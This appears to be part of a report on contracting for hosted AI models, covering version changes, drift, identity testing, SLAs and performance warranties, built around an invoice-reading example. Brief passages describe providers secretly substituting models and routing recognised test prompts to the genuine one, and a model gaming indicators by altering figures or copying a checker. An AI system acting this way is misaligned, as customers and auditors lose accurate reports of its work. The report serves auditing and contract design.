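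These rules limit what the invoice vendor can promise. If its supplier gives 60 days' notice, the vendor can't safely promise customers 90 days on the same model unless it has a second model ready. OpenAI sells capacity on "one specific model snapshot" for at least 30 days at a time (*Scale Tier for API Customers*), but buying capacity does not by itself postpone the model's retirement. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this probably suits only large customers.

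### OpenAI's clause on reduced functionality

Model retirements come with a date, but for other changes an OpenAI customer depends on a clause in the services agreement. The May 2025 text requires OpenAI to notify the customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to choose to terminate, with thirty days' written notice. The clause does not cover beta features, which OpenAI may change at any time without notice.

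The clause still seems to be in effect. ConductAtlas quotes the same five-day sentence from an August 2026 capture of the agreement that took effect that January.

The notice provision would help little if an update caused the model to misread more invoice totals. OpenAI may not know that the update made the model worse at reading invoices, and it could reasonably regard a model that improved on most tasks as having more functionality. Even if OpenAI gives notice, five business days is enough time to rerun the saved invoices but not to collect a month of new ones.

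Leaving may also be expensive. Under the May 2025 text, unpaid minimum commitments fall due immediately on termination unless the customer terminates "for cause". If the invoice vendor commits to spend $36,000 on a model over a year and leaves after paying $12,000, it could owe the other $24,000 at once, because it is unclear from the text whether a harmful update counts as a cause. A better clause would let the customer leave within 60 days of any update that raises errors on the saved invoices by an agreed amount, and would cancel the remaining commitment.

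### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of drift is now mostly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

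Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which help a chat window display the code but stop it from running unless someone removes them. The paper's first draft had also tested only primes, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the fall mostly reflected a change in GPT-4's default guess. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised draft that included composites, which partly attributes the fall to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked.

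The objection is right about the model's ability, but a change in format can still cost the customer money. If the invoice reader started returning "$1,340.00 incl. tax" instead of "1340.00", the accounting software might reject every result. The example contract doesn't count format differences as errors, so it needs a separate promise about format.

### Faults in 2025 and 2026

A model's answers can also get worse when the model itself hasn't changed. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between August 5 and September 4, 2025, with a greater effect in the last week. A separate bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. On September 17, the company published a technical account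 of three bugs in all.

The faults were in the systems that ran the models, and the models had not changed, so even customers that had named a snapshot of Sonnet 4 in their software got worse answers. Anthropic stated that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand, and said users' detailed reports had helped it find the bugs. It deserves credit for saying so, but the first bug lasted a month, and a customer that relied on Anthropic's monitoring would have learned of it only afterwards.

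Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes, and this time two were deliberate changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without its earlier reasoning for what it was doing. On April 16 the company added an instruction that, among other limits, kept final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

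Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by April 20. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one test. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had been using different builds from the public. It also describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it largely matches the symptoms she described. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits.

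The API was unaffected, so a vendor that called the same models directly and wrote its own instructions would have noticed no change. A business that needs stable behaviour has good reason to use the API directly, though this would not have protected it from the faults of 2025.

### Tests of model identity

A promise to serve a particular model is closer to a conventional guarantee than a promise of accuracy is, because a single undisclosed switch breaks it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as secretly running a different model from the one the customer pays for. Substitution is hard to prove because customers can't see the machines that run the model.

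They can, however, compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about two samples of text. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The test then lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. From these counts it calculates

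difference = average match within the trusted sample + average match within the service's sample − 2 × average match between the samples

Suppose two trusted answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If a trusted answer and a service answer also match at 20 on average, the difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 14, it is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To check whether chance could explain a difference of 12, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often the difference is at least as large.

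In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected a typical distortion, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely, 77.4% of the time. It nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. Perplexity's services failed every test, while Together AI's passed every one. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

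A failed test shows that a service's answers are different, but not necessarily worse. On programming problems, the size of the difference correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy. A customer that uses the service to process invoices should therefore rerun its saved invoices before claiming that it received a worse product.

Later researchers made the tests cheap enough to run continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Nobody outside the companies could confirm most of these. When the researchers asked, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

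*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the model's most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so that even a slight change in the model alters the answer. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average service. One change it detected matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Customers' software would still have requested the old model by name, so only customers who read the changelog would have known about the switch.

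Unofficial resellers are a much greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Of the 24 model connections tested, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its characteristic way of answering chosen questions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed check is evidence, but not proof, that another model was substituted, and that it does not show intent. They also chose the three resellers from 17 partly for popularity, so the failure rate may not hold for the rest.

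A reseller might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it sends a fifth of the invoices to a model that misreads 6% and the rest to one that misreads 2%, the overall rate is 2.8%, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for such mixing and tries to estimate the substituted share. A dishonest provider might also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so test prompts should look like ordinary work.

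Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. Cryptography can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one answer from a small image model. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running is probably more practical. For most buyers, the sensible course is to buy from the model company or a documented partner and name the model in the contract.

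### How many invoices to check each month

Identity tests can miss faults that affect only a few answers, and they can't detect a change in the customer's own invoices. For those, clerks have to keep checking a fresh random sample. The necessary size depends on how small a rise the customer wants to catch. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the higher one, a standard approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

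The number 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 3%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.171) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

The clerks would raise the alarm at 37 or more errors, while a service with an error rate of exactly 2% should average 28. Because errors come in whole numbers, the actual false alarm rate is slightly under 6%.

| Rise to detect | Invoices to check | Monthly cost at $2 each | Monthly cost of the extra errors |
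|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 5,200 | $10,400 | $10,000 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | $2,800 | $20,000 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | $780 | $40,000 |

Checking for a rise of one percentage point is clearly worthwhile if such rises are at all common. Checking for a rise of half a point costs more each month than the errors would, so a bug that spoiled one reading in 200, as a brief fault might, would probably go undetected. The 1,400-invoice check would catch it only about 39% of the time in any month.

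These figures apply when the customer compares a sample with a fixed limit of 2%. To show instead that June was worse than March, the customer needs about 3,000 invoices from each month, because both samples contain chance variation. Monitoring a contract that sets a limit therefore means checking fewer invoices than monitoring one that promises "no deterioration".

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A service that stays at exactly 2% has about an even chance of triggering at least one in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second sample, and no penalty should apply until the result is known.

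Alternatively, the clerks can keep a running score. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors models with such scores, called e-values, and the same idea works for invoices. The score starts at 1. Each misread invoice multiplies it by 1.5, which is 3% divided by 2%, and each correct one multiplies it by 97/98. If the true error rate is 2% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many invoices the clerks check. If the rate is 3% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 1,400 invoices on average, and if it is 10%, after only about 100. Clerks can therefore catch a serious fault within days by checking a few dozen invoices a day. The score falls during months with few errors and then takes longer to reach 20 when errors increase, so the clerks should restart it regularly, although this causes some extra false alarms.

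### Predetermined change control plans

Monitoring finds a bad update after it has done some harm, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review planned updates to medical devices beforehand. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is slow for a model that its makers could improve every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application for a device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

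Under the guidance, a manufacturer should describe in its plan the specific changes it intends to make, set out a protocol for each, and assess their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. Each protocol should cover the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, the maker of a program that finds diabetic damage in eye photographs might retrain it for a new camera if the retrained program still detects an agreed share of cases in that camera's images. Using the program to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan.

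A vendor and customer can agree on a plan like this in an ordinary contract. The plan for the invoice reader could be short.

| Change | Test | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or new instructions or settings | At most 12 more errors than the accepted version on the 2,000 saved invoices | Before release, with 14 days' notice |
| A different underlying model | Both versions read a month of invoices, and clerks read those on which they disagree | Before release, with 60 days' notice |
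| An urgent security fix | The saved invoices | Within five days after release, with a rollback or a repair if it fails |
| A new task, such as paying suppliers | A new specification and acceptance test | Outside the plan |

The allowance of 12 errors accounts for chance differences between versions. If two versions are equally accurate but exactly one of them misreads each of 40 invoices, the newer one will exceed the allowance only about 2% of the time. Every update must be compared with the version the customer originally accepted. If each were compared only with the previous version, five updates could add 60 errors and raise the error rate on the saved invoices from 2% to 5% without any update failing.

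The parallel run for a new model measures the change in errors far more precisely than a sample does. Suppose the two versions disagree on 1,000 of 50,000 invoices. Clerks check those 1,000 at a cost of $2,000 and find that only the new version is right on 600, only the old one is right on 300, and both are wrong on 100. Nobody needs to check the other invoices, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on each, which doesn't affect the difference in errors. Barring mistakes by the clerks, the new version made exactly 300 fewer errors that month, a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the error rate. Both models must be available for the month-long run, which a 60-day notice period only just allows.

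A customer has less power than the FDA, which can refuse to authorise a plan. The vendor also can't list every change in advance, since it doesn't know how its model provider will change the serving system. The plan covers the changes that the vendor makes on purpose, and the monthly sample has to detect the others.

### Freezing a version

Some customers would rather forbid updates. A freeze keeps the acceptance test relevant for longer, and it suits a business whose staff have learned where the service tends to go wrong. But a freeze on a hosted model can't last indefinitely. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has committed to preserving the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models, but customers can't use a model that is only in storage.

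A freeze also costs the customer money when a newer version would make fewer errors. If the old version misreads 2% of invoices and the newer one would misread 1.4%, staying with the old one costs $12,000 a month in avoidable errors. A customer that freezes for a year and then has to move within 60 days may also have to adapt to several generations of model changes at once.

Security fixes are the strongest reason against a complete freeze. Most change the conventional code around the model, and the vendor can usually install these without affecting how the model reads a total. Fixes to filters are harder because a filter meant to block hidden instructions in documents might also reject a genuine invoice that tells the customer to "disregard previous reminders". Delaying the fix could expose every customer to an attack, while installing it might send a few hundred more invoices to the clerks.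 The vendor should normally install it at once and test afterwards, counting the rejected invoices towards the 4% that the service may decline.

A business that needs a fixed model can run an openly available one on its own machines. It then controls the model, its instructions and the serving system, but it has to find and install every security fix itself and gets no improvements until it tests and adopts another model. For a hosted invoice reader, freezing the model and its instructions for about six months is probably better. Security fixes should be exempt from the freeze, and any promising successor should run in parallel with the current model as soon as it appears.

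## Service levels for availability, speed and quality

A service level agreement fixes in advance what the vendor owes the customer for each month in which the service falls short. Clerks who check a monthly sample can find that the service has got worse, but that finding does not by itself entitle the customer to any money. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* distinguishes these agreements from internal reliability targets, which have no contractual consequence, and notes that most service level agreements cover uptime.

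### How a service level is built

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) is a short agreement, with all the usual parts, for a service that rents out models from several companies. The indicator, or quantity measured, is the share of a customer's requests that do not return error code 500, which a server sends when it fails. AWS calculates this share for each five-minute interval and averages the results over the monthly billing cycle. It commits to an average of at least 99.9%, so a customer that sends requests around the clock could see 43.2 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month without a breach.

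AWS excludes failures outside its reasonable control, failures that the customer causes, and unavailability caused by underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working. The customer may therefore have no claim if the fault lies in the model's own software, even during a complete outage.

To claim a credit, the customer has to put "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line of a support case, list every five-minute interval with failures, and attach its logs. AWS must receive all this by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, and grants the credit only if it confirms the figures. The credit is 10% of the month's charges in the affected region if uptime is below 99.9%, 25% if it is below 99%, and 100% if it is below 95%. It is applied as a discount on future bills and is normally the customer's only remedy.

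When AWS calculates Bedrock's uptime, it counts any interval in which the customer sent no requests as fully available. Suppose an invoice vendor sends each day's scans during one hour at night and gives up if they fail. If Bedrock is down for that hour on seven nights, the vendor loses almost a quarter of its batches, but uptime is still 99.03% because AWS counts only seven of the month's 720 hours as unavailable. If the outages lasted longer than the hour and the vendor's software retried every five minutes, AWS would count their full length, and the vendor might earn a larger credit.

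### OpenAI's uptime and speed commitments

OpenAI charges more for its Fast mode, which processes requests more quickly and was called Priority processing until July 30, 2026. The November 2026 table of models in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* has 27 entries, all with a 99.9% uptime commitment for eligible enterprise customers. Twenty also have a speed commitment, which ranges from 50 to 100 tokens per second, but the other seven, which make up the whole GPT-6 family, do not.

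OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* confirms that GPT-6 Astra has no speed commitment but gives no reason. A customer who needs a written promise of speed has to use an older model, although the lack of a commitment is not evidence that the GPT-6 models are slow. The older model may also cost more. For short requests in Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-5, which has a speed commitment, shuts down on December 11, 2026.

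The commitment for GPT-5.6 Sol is "99% > 80 tokens per second". OpenAI explains in a footnote to a similar table that it calculates speed from the median request in each five-minute interval. The commitment therefore seems to require the median to exceed 80 tokens per second in at least 99% of intervals. A 30-day month has 8,640 intervals, so the median could fall short in 86 of them, or about seven hours, without a breach. Almost half the requests can be slow even in an interval that passes. For example, an interval with five requests running at 10, 15, 85, 90 and 95 tokens per second passes because the median is 85.

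The table alone does not entitle a customer to credits for missed speed targets. OpenAI says eligible enterprise agreements "may" provide them, so a customer should check whether its own agreement does. If Fast mode is already running slowly and a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may process some of the requests at standard speed. It also advises customers not to use Fast mode for large data-processing jobs, which would include an invoice vendor's rush of scans at month end.

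OpenAI also sells reserved capacity for newer models. Its *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes reservations, measured in dollars per minute, that give access to a model even at busy times. A customer that reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 in one minute pays the extra 75 cents at normal rates. That reservation costs $86,400 over a 30-day month before any discount. The invoice vendor that spends $3,000 a month on its model uses about seven cents a minute on average, so with this reservation it would pay mostly for capacity it did not need.

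### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Anthropic promises its direct customers the least. Its *Service tiers* offers "best-effort availability" on the standard tier. A Priority Tier targets 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it does not support several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who want an uptime commitment may do better to buy Claude through Bedrock, because the AWS agreement covers the models available there.

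Google's commitment for its Gemini models appears in Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on June 30, 2026. The Azure figures below come from Microsoft (2025), the December 2025 edition of its service levels for all online services. A December 2026 edition is now available from Microsoft's *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services*, and a buyer should check it before relying on these figures.

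| Service | Uptime commitment | Credit for missed uptime | Speed commitment | Deadline for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fast mode | 99.9% | Depends on the customer's agreement | 50 to 100 tokens per second, but none for GPT-6 models | Depends on the customer's agreement |
| Claude API, standard tier | None (best effort) | None | None | None |
| Azure AI Foundry Models | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% | A target for each model on reserved capacity; 10% credit | 60 days after the incident |
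| Gemini on Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 60 to 110 tokens per second for three Gemini 2.5 models on reserved capacity; credits of 10% to 50% | 30 days after becoming eligible |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | None | End of the second billing cycle after the incident |

Google appears to promise less uptime than Microsoft and AWS, but the three define uptime differently. Google Cloud counts a minute as downtime only if it falls within a period of at least five minutes when more than 5% of requests fail, and it counts each such minute in full. Microsoft and AWS average the failures instead.

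| Fault | Google's definition | Microsoft's and AWS's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of requests fail all month | 100% uptime, no credit | 96% uptime, 25% credit |
| 10% of requests fail for four hours | 99.44% uptime, 10% credit | 99.94% uptime, no credit |

The customer loses far more in the first case, and Google's definition does not account for it. Google's definition is more generous for short, partial outages. A buyer should therefore apply each definition to its own record of past failures before comparing the percentages.

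Speed commitments need to be read with the same care. Google Cloud starts timing at the first visible token of the answer, so it leaves out the time the request spends waiting and the time the model spends reasoning beforehand. It counts only responses of more than 75 tokens that the server sends piece by piece. The commitment would therefore not cover a service that returned only invoice totals, which take perhaps ten tokens each. Microsoft counts short answers, but if all the tokens arrive within a second, it records the speed as exactly the target.

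Customers on ordinary pay-per-token terms often have no speed commitment. Microsoft's *Provisioned throughput* lists speed commitments only for priority processing and reserved capacity, not for standard or batch processing. Google and Microsoft also exclude errors caused by a customer exceeding its quota, which are likely when demand suddenly rises.

### What the credits pay for

Credits rise in steps, so they follow the customer's losses only roughly. *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates for buyers, gives the example of a customer with a monthly bill of $180,000, who would receive the same $18,000 credit for an outage of 95 minutes as for one of six hours. Redress advises buyers not to spend negotiating time on a higher uptime percentage. In the 12 to 18 reviews it ran in 2024 and 2025, every incident that caused measurable business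 damage was a severe slowdown in a service that was still responding. The sample is small and Redress sells this advice, but its arithmetic supports the point, because a promise of 99.95% instead of 99.9% mostly changes when a small credit begins.

An uptime credit could be adequate for the invoice customer. Suppose its contract copies Microsoft's percentages and the service is down for a whole eight-hour working day. Uptime for the month is 98.89%, so the customer gets back 25% of its $20,000 fee, or $5,000. About 2,300 invoices arrive on an average working day, and paying clerks $2 each to read them would cost $4,600, though many of the invoices could wait until the next day.

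If the service has 100% uptime and answers every request on time but misreads 10% of the invoices, it makes 5,000 errors, 4,000 more than the contract allows. At $40 each, the extra errors cost the customer $160,000 a month, but the customer gets no credit because the service met its uptime and speed targets. Redress Compliance likewise lists a decline in model quality among the risks that Azure's service level does not cover.

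Uptime and speed commitments can even make quality worse. An overloaded service could return a blank total with a success code, and its uptime would remain perfect. A vendor that is missing a speed target could switch to a smaller model or make the current one reason less. Anthropic made a similar trade in March 2026, when it reduced Claude Code's default reasoning, though no contract required it to.

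### A quality service level for spam filters

Vendors have paid credits for poor quality before. Microsoft promises that its business email filter will catch at least 99% of incoming spam, measured each day. If the filter falls below that level for more than a quarter of the month, the customer gets a 25% credit. The credit rises to 50% for more than half the month and 100% for the whole month. Spam filters commonly use learned models, so this is a close precedent for other AI products.

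A second service level covers legitimate business email that the filter treats as spam. The customer gets a 25% credit if such errors exceed one in 250,000 of all messages processed, 50% if they exceed one in 10,000, and 100% if they exceed one in 100. The two levels work well together because a filter that blocked everything would catch all the spam but fail to meet the second level. The invoice contract likewise limits both misread and declined invoices.

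Both rates are hard to measure. Because people disagree about what counts as spam, Microsoft estimates the rates itself, in "good faith", from evidence that the customer supplies. It excludes email that is mostly not in English. It also doesn't count legitimate messages sent to the junk folder, although a user who overlooks one there may lose just as much. If the filter blocks a message completely, the customer may find out only when the sender complains.

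Very low limits also produce odd results for small customers. If a business receives 50,000 messages a month, a single wrongly blocked message exceeds the limit of one in 250,000. The term is generous if the customer can prove the error, but the resulting credit reflects chance more than the filter's quality.

### AgentSLA

AI agents have no equivalent standard. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open research question whether independently developed agents can work together under contracts and reliability expectations like those for ordinary web services. The most concrete proposal is *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025), which combines a list of qualities to promise with a language for writing the promises.

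Jouneaux and Cabot's quality model extends ISO/IEC 25010, the general software standard. It broadens existing entries, so that functional correctness includes the accuracy of a model's results. It also adds a group for sustainability, such as the energy used in training and operation, and another for properties of the output, including conciseness and consistency. Another addition is autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do without asking the user for more information. Some entries are far from usable in a contract. For example, Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that creativity and diversity have no precise known measures.

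An agreement in the AgentSLA language is a structured, machine-readable text file made up of guarantee terms. Each term specifies the agent it covers, any conditions that must hold first, and one or more objectives that compare a measurement with a limit. In the paper's example, an agent's average time to first token over its last ten messages must be less than one second.

Unlike older languages for service levels, the language lets the parties state the uncertainty of each measurement and measure drift. A drift measurement subtracts the average over one period from the average over the next, so the parties can promise stability as well as a minimum level. But a series of small declines can stay within a drift limit, just as it can go unnoticed when the customer compares each update only with the previous one, so the contract should also include a fixed limit.

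Jouneaux and Cabot discussed the quality model with industrial partners in a research project, and describe it as only partially validated. They did not test the language on a working service. Their software checks whether an agreement is well formed, for example whether a time limit has a valid unit. It does not measure an agent's performance, though they suggest that other tools could generate monitors from the agreement.

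AgentSLA could express only part of the invoice contract. Accuracy is a built-in measurement, so the parties could require at least 98%. But users cannot define their own measurements, which rules out a separate limit on totals that are wrong by more than $100. The guarantee terms also contain no credits or claim procedure. AgentSLA could help software compare agents or raise alarms, but the parties would still need an ordinary contract to define a correct total and specify what happens if too few totals are correct.

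### Choosing quality indicators

Software can record several signs of quality for every invoice with almost no effort, but most are easy to manipulate.

| Indicator | Who measures it | Extra cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of results in a valid format | Software | Almost none | The vendor returns tidy but wrong totals |
| Share of invoices whose charges and tax add up to the total | Software | Almost none | The vendor's model changes a charge to make the sum work |
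| Share of invoices declined | Software | Almost none | The vendor's model guesses instead |
| Share of totals on which a second model agrees | Another vendor's model | The second model's fee | The vendor tunes its model to copy the second one, including its mistakes |
| Share of totals that the customer's staff correct | The accounting software's log | Almost none | The vendor makes corrections awkward, or the customer "corrects" right totals to earn a credit |
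| Error rate in a random sample | Clerks | $2,800 a month for 1,400 invoices | The vendor takes extra care over the sampled invoices |

Corrections seem the most practical measure of quality because staff already make them as part of their work, but the correction rate depends heavily on how closely staff check. If the service misreads 2% of invoices and staff catch half of the errors, the correction rate is 1%. If staff get busier and catch only a quarter, the rate falls to 0.5%, and the service seems to have improved even though it makes as many errors as before.

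The same problem is worse for products whose results are harder to judge. A company with a customer-support agent can easily count the conversations that end without a transfer to a human, but the vendor can improve that figure by making the transfer hard to find. Counting the customers who come back within a week about the same problem helps expose this. Neither count shows whether the agent gave correct advice, so someone who knows the company's policies has to read a sample of conversations to check.

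Human grading of a sample is much harder to game, if nobody knows in advance which cases the graders will see, but a sample contains few rare errors. The contract allows serious errors on 0.2% of invoices, so 1,400 invoices should contain about three. If the parties set the alarm to go off at seven serious errors, to keep false alarms below 5%, it would go off in only about one month in three even if the serious error rate doubled. Software can also flag any total far outside a supplier's usual range so that a clerk can check it. This finds some serious errors before the customer pays, but it can't measure the overall rate, because a wrong total may fall within the usual range.

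A longer measurement window also makes small rises in the error rate easier to detect. If the customer combines three monthly samples into one of 4,200 invoices and sets the limit at 100 errors, its chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% increases from 39% to about 70%, with just under a 5% chance of a false alarm. The clerks do no extra work, but the customer may wait three months for a credit. The parties can keep a monthly limit for large rises and add a quarterly limit for small ones, though using both produces more false alarms than using either alone.

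The credit should depend on the clerks' sample, not on the indicators. If money depends on an indicator, the vendor has a reason to improve the figure in whatever way is easiest, and the customer has a reason to make it look worse. The indicators are still useful as warnings. If the share of invoices whose charges add up to the total drops sharply, the clerks can check a few hundred extra invoices that week instead of waiting for the end of the month.

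## Writing a performance warranty and pricing its breach

A performance warranty promises a measured result. It combines the specification and the monthly sample with agreed terms for how much the vendor owes the customer if the sample shows a breach, how long the vendor has to repair the service, and when the customer may leave.

### Seven terms for the invoice reader

The vendor could offer these terms, in which the figures are again invented:

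1. The service will misread at most 2% of eligible invoices in any calendar month.
2. Eligible invoices are the printed ones that the specification covers, up to 60,000 a month.
3. After each month ends, a computer picks 1,400 eligible invoices at random, and clerks read them without seeing the service's totals. If the service misread 37 or more, the clerks read another 1,400, and the error rate in that second sample becomes the month's official rate.
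4. The customer sends unedited files, keeps the vendor's settings, and gives the vendor a copy of each misread invoice within ten days of finding it. It also gives 30 days' notice before adding suppliers who will send more than 5% of its invoices.
5. If the official rate is above 2%, the vendor has 30 days to repair the service or go back to the last version that passed.
6. For each such month, including the repair period, the vendor pays $30 for every misreading above the limit, up to $240,000 a year. It pays whether or not the customer caught the errors, and despite any clause that excludes indirect losses.
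7. If the service fails again after the repair period, or fails in three months out of any twelve, the customer may leave within 60 days. It then owes no further minimum payments and gets back any fees it paid in advance.

The specification's limits on serious errors and declined invoices still apply. The payments depend only on the overall error rate, because a sample of 1,400 contains too few serious errors to measure their rate.

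| Part | What it prevents | How the vendor might exploit it | How the customer might exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Disputes over whether one misreading is a breach | It lets a 1% error rate slide to just under 2% | It signs up because its invoices are unusually hard to read |
| Eligible invoices | Claims over handwriting | It finds fault with a scan after misreading it | It reads the easy invoices itself and sends the rest |
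| Measurement | Arguments from anecdotes | It takes extra care over invoices it expects clerks to check | Its clerks count doubtful readings as errors |
| Customer's duties | Blaming the vendor for the customer's changes | It refuses to pay because of a trivial lapse | It scans carelessly, just above the minimum resolution |
| Time to repair | Losing the contract over one bad month | It repairs the service, then lets it slip again | It sends the misread invoices late, so the vendor runs out of time |
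| Payment | Arguments over what each error cost | It pays and never repairs the fault | It profits from errors that its staff catch |
| Right to leave | Paying for a service that keeps failing | It installs a new version and asks to restart the count | It uses an old failure to escape a contract it no longer wants |

The payment is the hardest term to set. Paying only for errors that nobody caught would make the customer careless. Paying for every misreading avoids this, because a customer that catches an error saves $40 and still receives $30. But if the customer's staff already catch three quarters of the errors, a misreading costs it only $10 on average, apart from the staff's time, so each one above the limit earns it a net $20. Such a customer should get a lower payment. The payment should also stay close to a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts generally refuse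 to enforce an agreed sum that works as a penalty.

The official error rate comes from the second sample alone because the first may have triggered the alarm by chance, so including it would overstate the rate. A service with an error rate of exactly 2% would still sometimes pay because of chance, but only about $130 a month on average. A service with a 3% error rate would not trigger the alarm in about one month in five, and would pay about $12,000 a month on average.

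A lapse by the customer should reduce the vendor's payment only by the amount due for the errors it caused. If the service makes 500 errors above the limit, and 100 of them result from a setting the customer changed, the vendor should still pay for 400. The vendor also has to keep paying during repairs, or it could let quality drop every other month and owe nothing for the errors made during each repair period.

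### What a breach costs

If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the service makes 500 extra errors a month. At $40 each, they cost the customer $20,000, as much as the whole fee. A 10% credit, the usual first tier for missed uptime, is worth $2,000.

| Error rate | Extra errors a month | Customer's extra loss | 10% credit | Refund of the whole fee | $30 per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
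| 2.5% | 250 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $7,500 |
| 3% | 500 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 5% | 1,500 | $60,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| 10% | 4,000 | $160,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |

A full refund is too generous for a small breach but covers only an eighth of the loss at a 10% error rate. A payment per error rises with the loss until total payments reach the yearly cap. At a 10% error rate, they reach it after two months, roughly when the customer gains the right to end the contract.

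The amount of the credit also determines whether the vendor has a reason to repair the service. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and would bring the rate back from 3% to 2%. A vendor that owes $2,000 a month would take more than two years to recover that cost and might prefer to keep paying. At $15,000 a month, it would recover the cost in under four months.

### How uncertainty affects the price

With 50,000 invoices a month, each percentage point above the limit costs the vendor 500 × $30, or $15,000. Ignoring sampling error, the promise therefore costs it

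expected monthly payment = $15,000 × average number of percentage points above 2%

where any error rate below 2% counts as zero. Very good months don't offset bad ones, so a vendor that is unsure of its error rate should charge more than one that knows it, even if both expect the same average.

A vendor that knows its service misreads 1.5% of this customer's invoices expects to pay almost nothing. A second vendor thinks there is an 80% chance that its rate is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 3.5%. Its average is also 1.5%, but its expected payment is 0.2 × 1.5 × $15,000 = $4,500 a month, more than a fifth of the fee.

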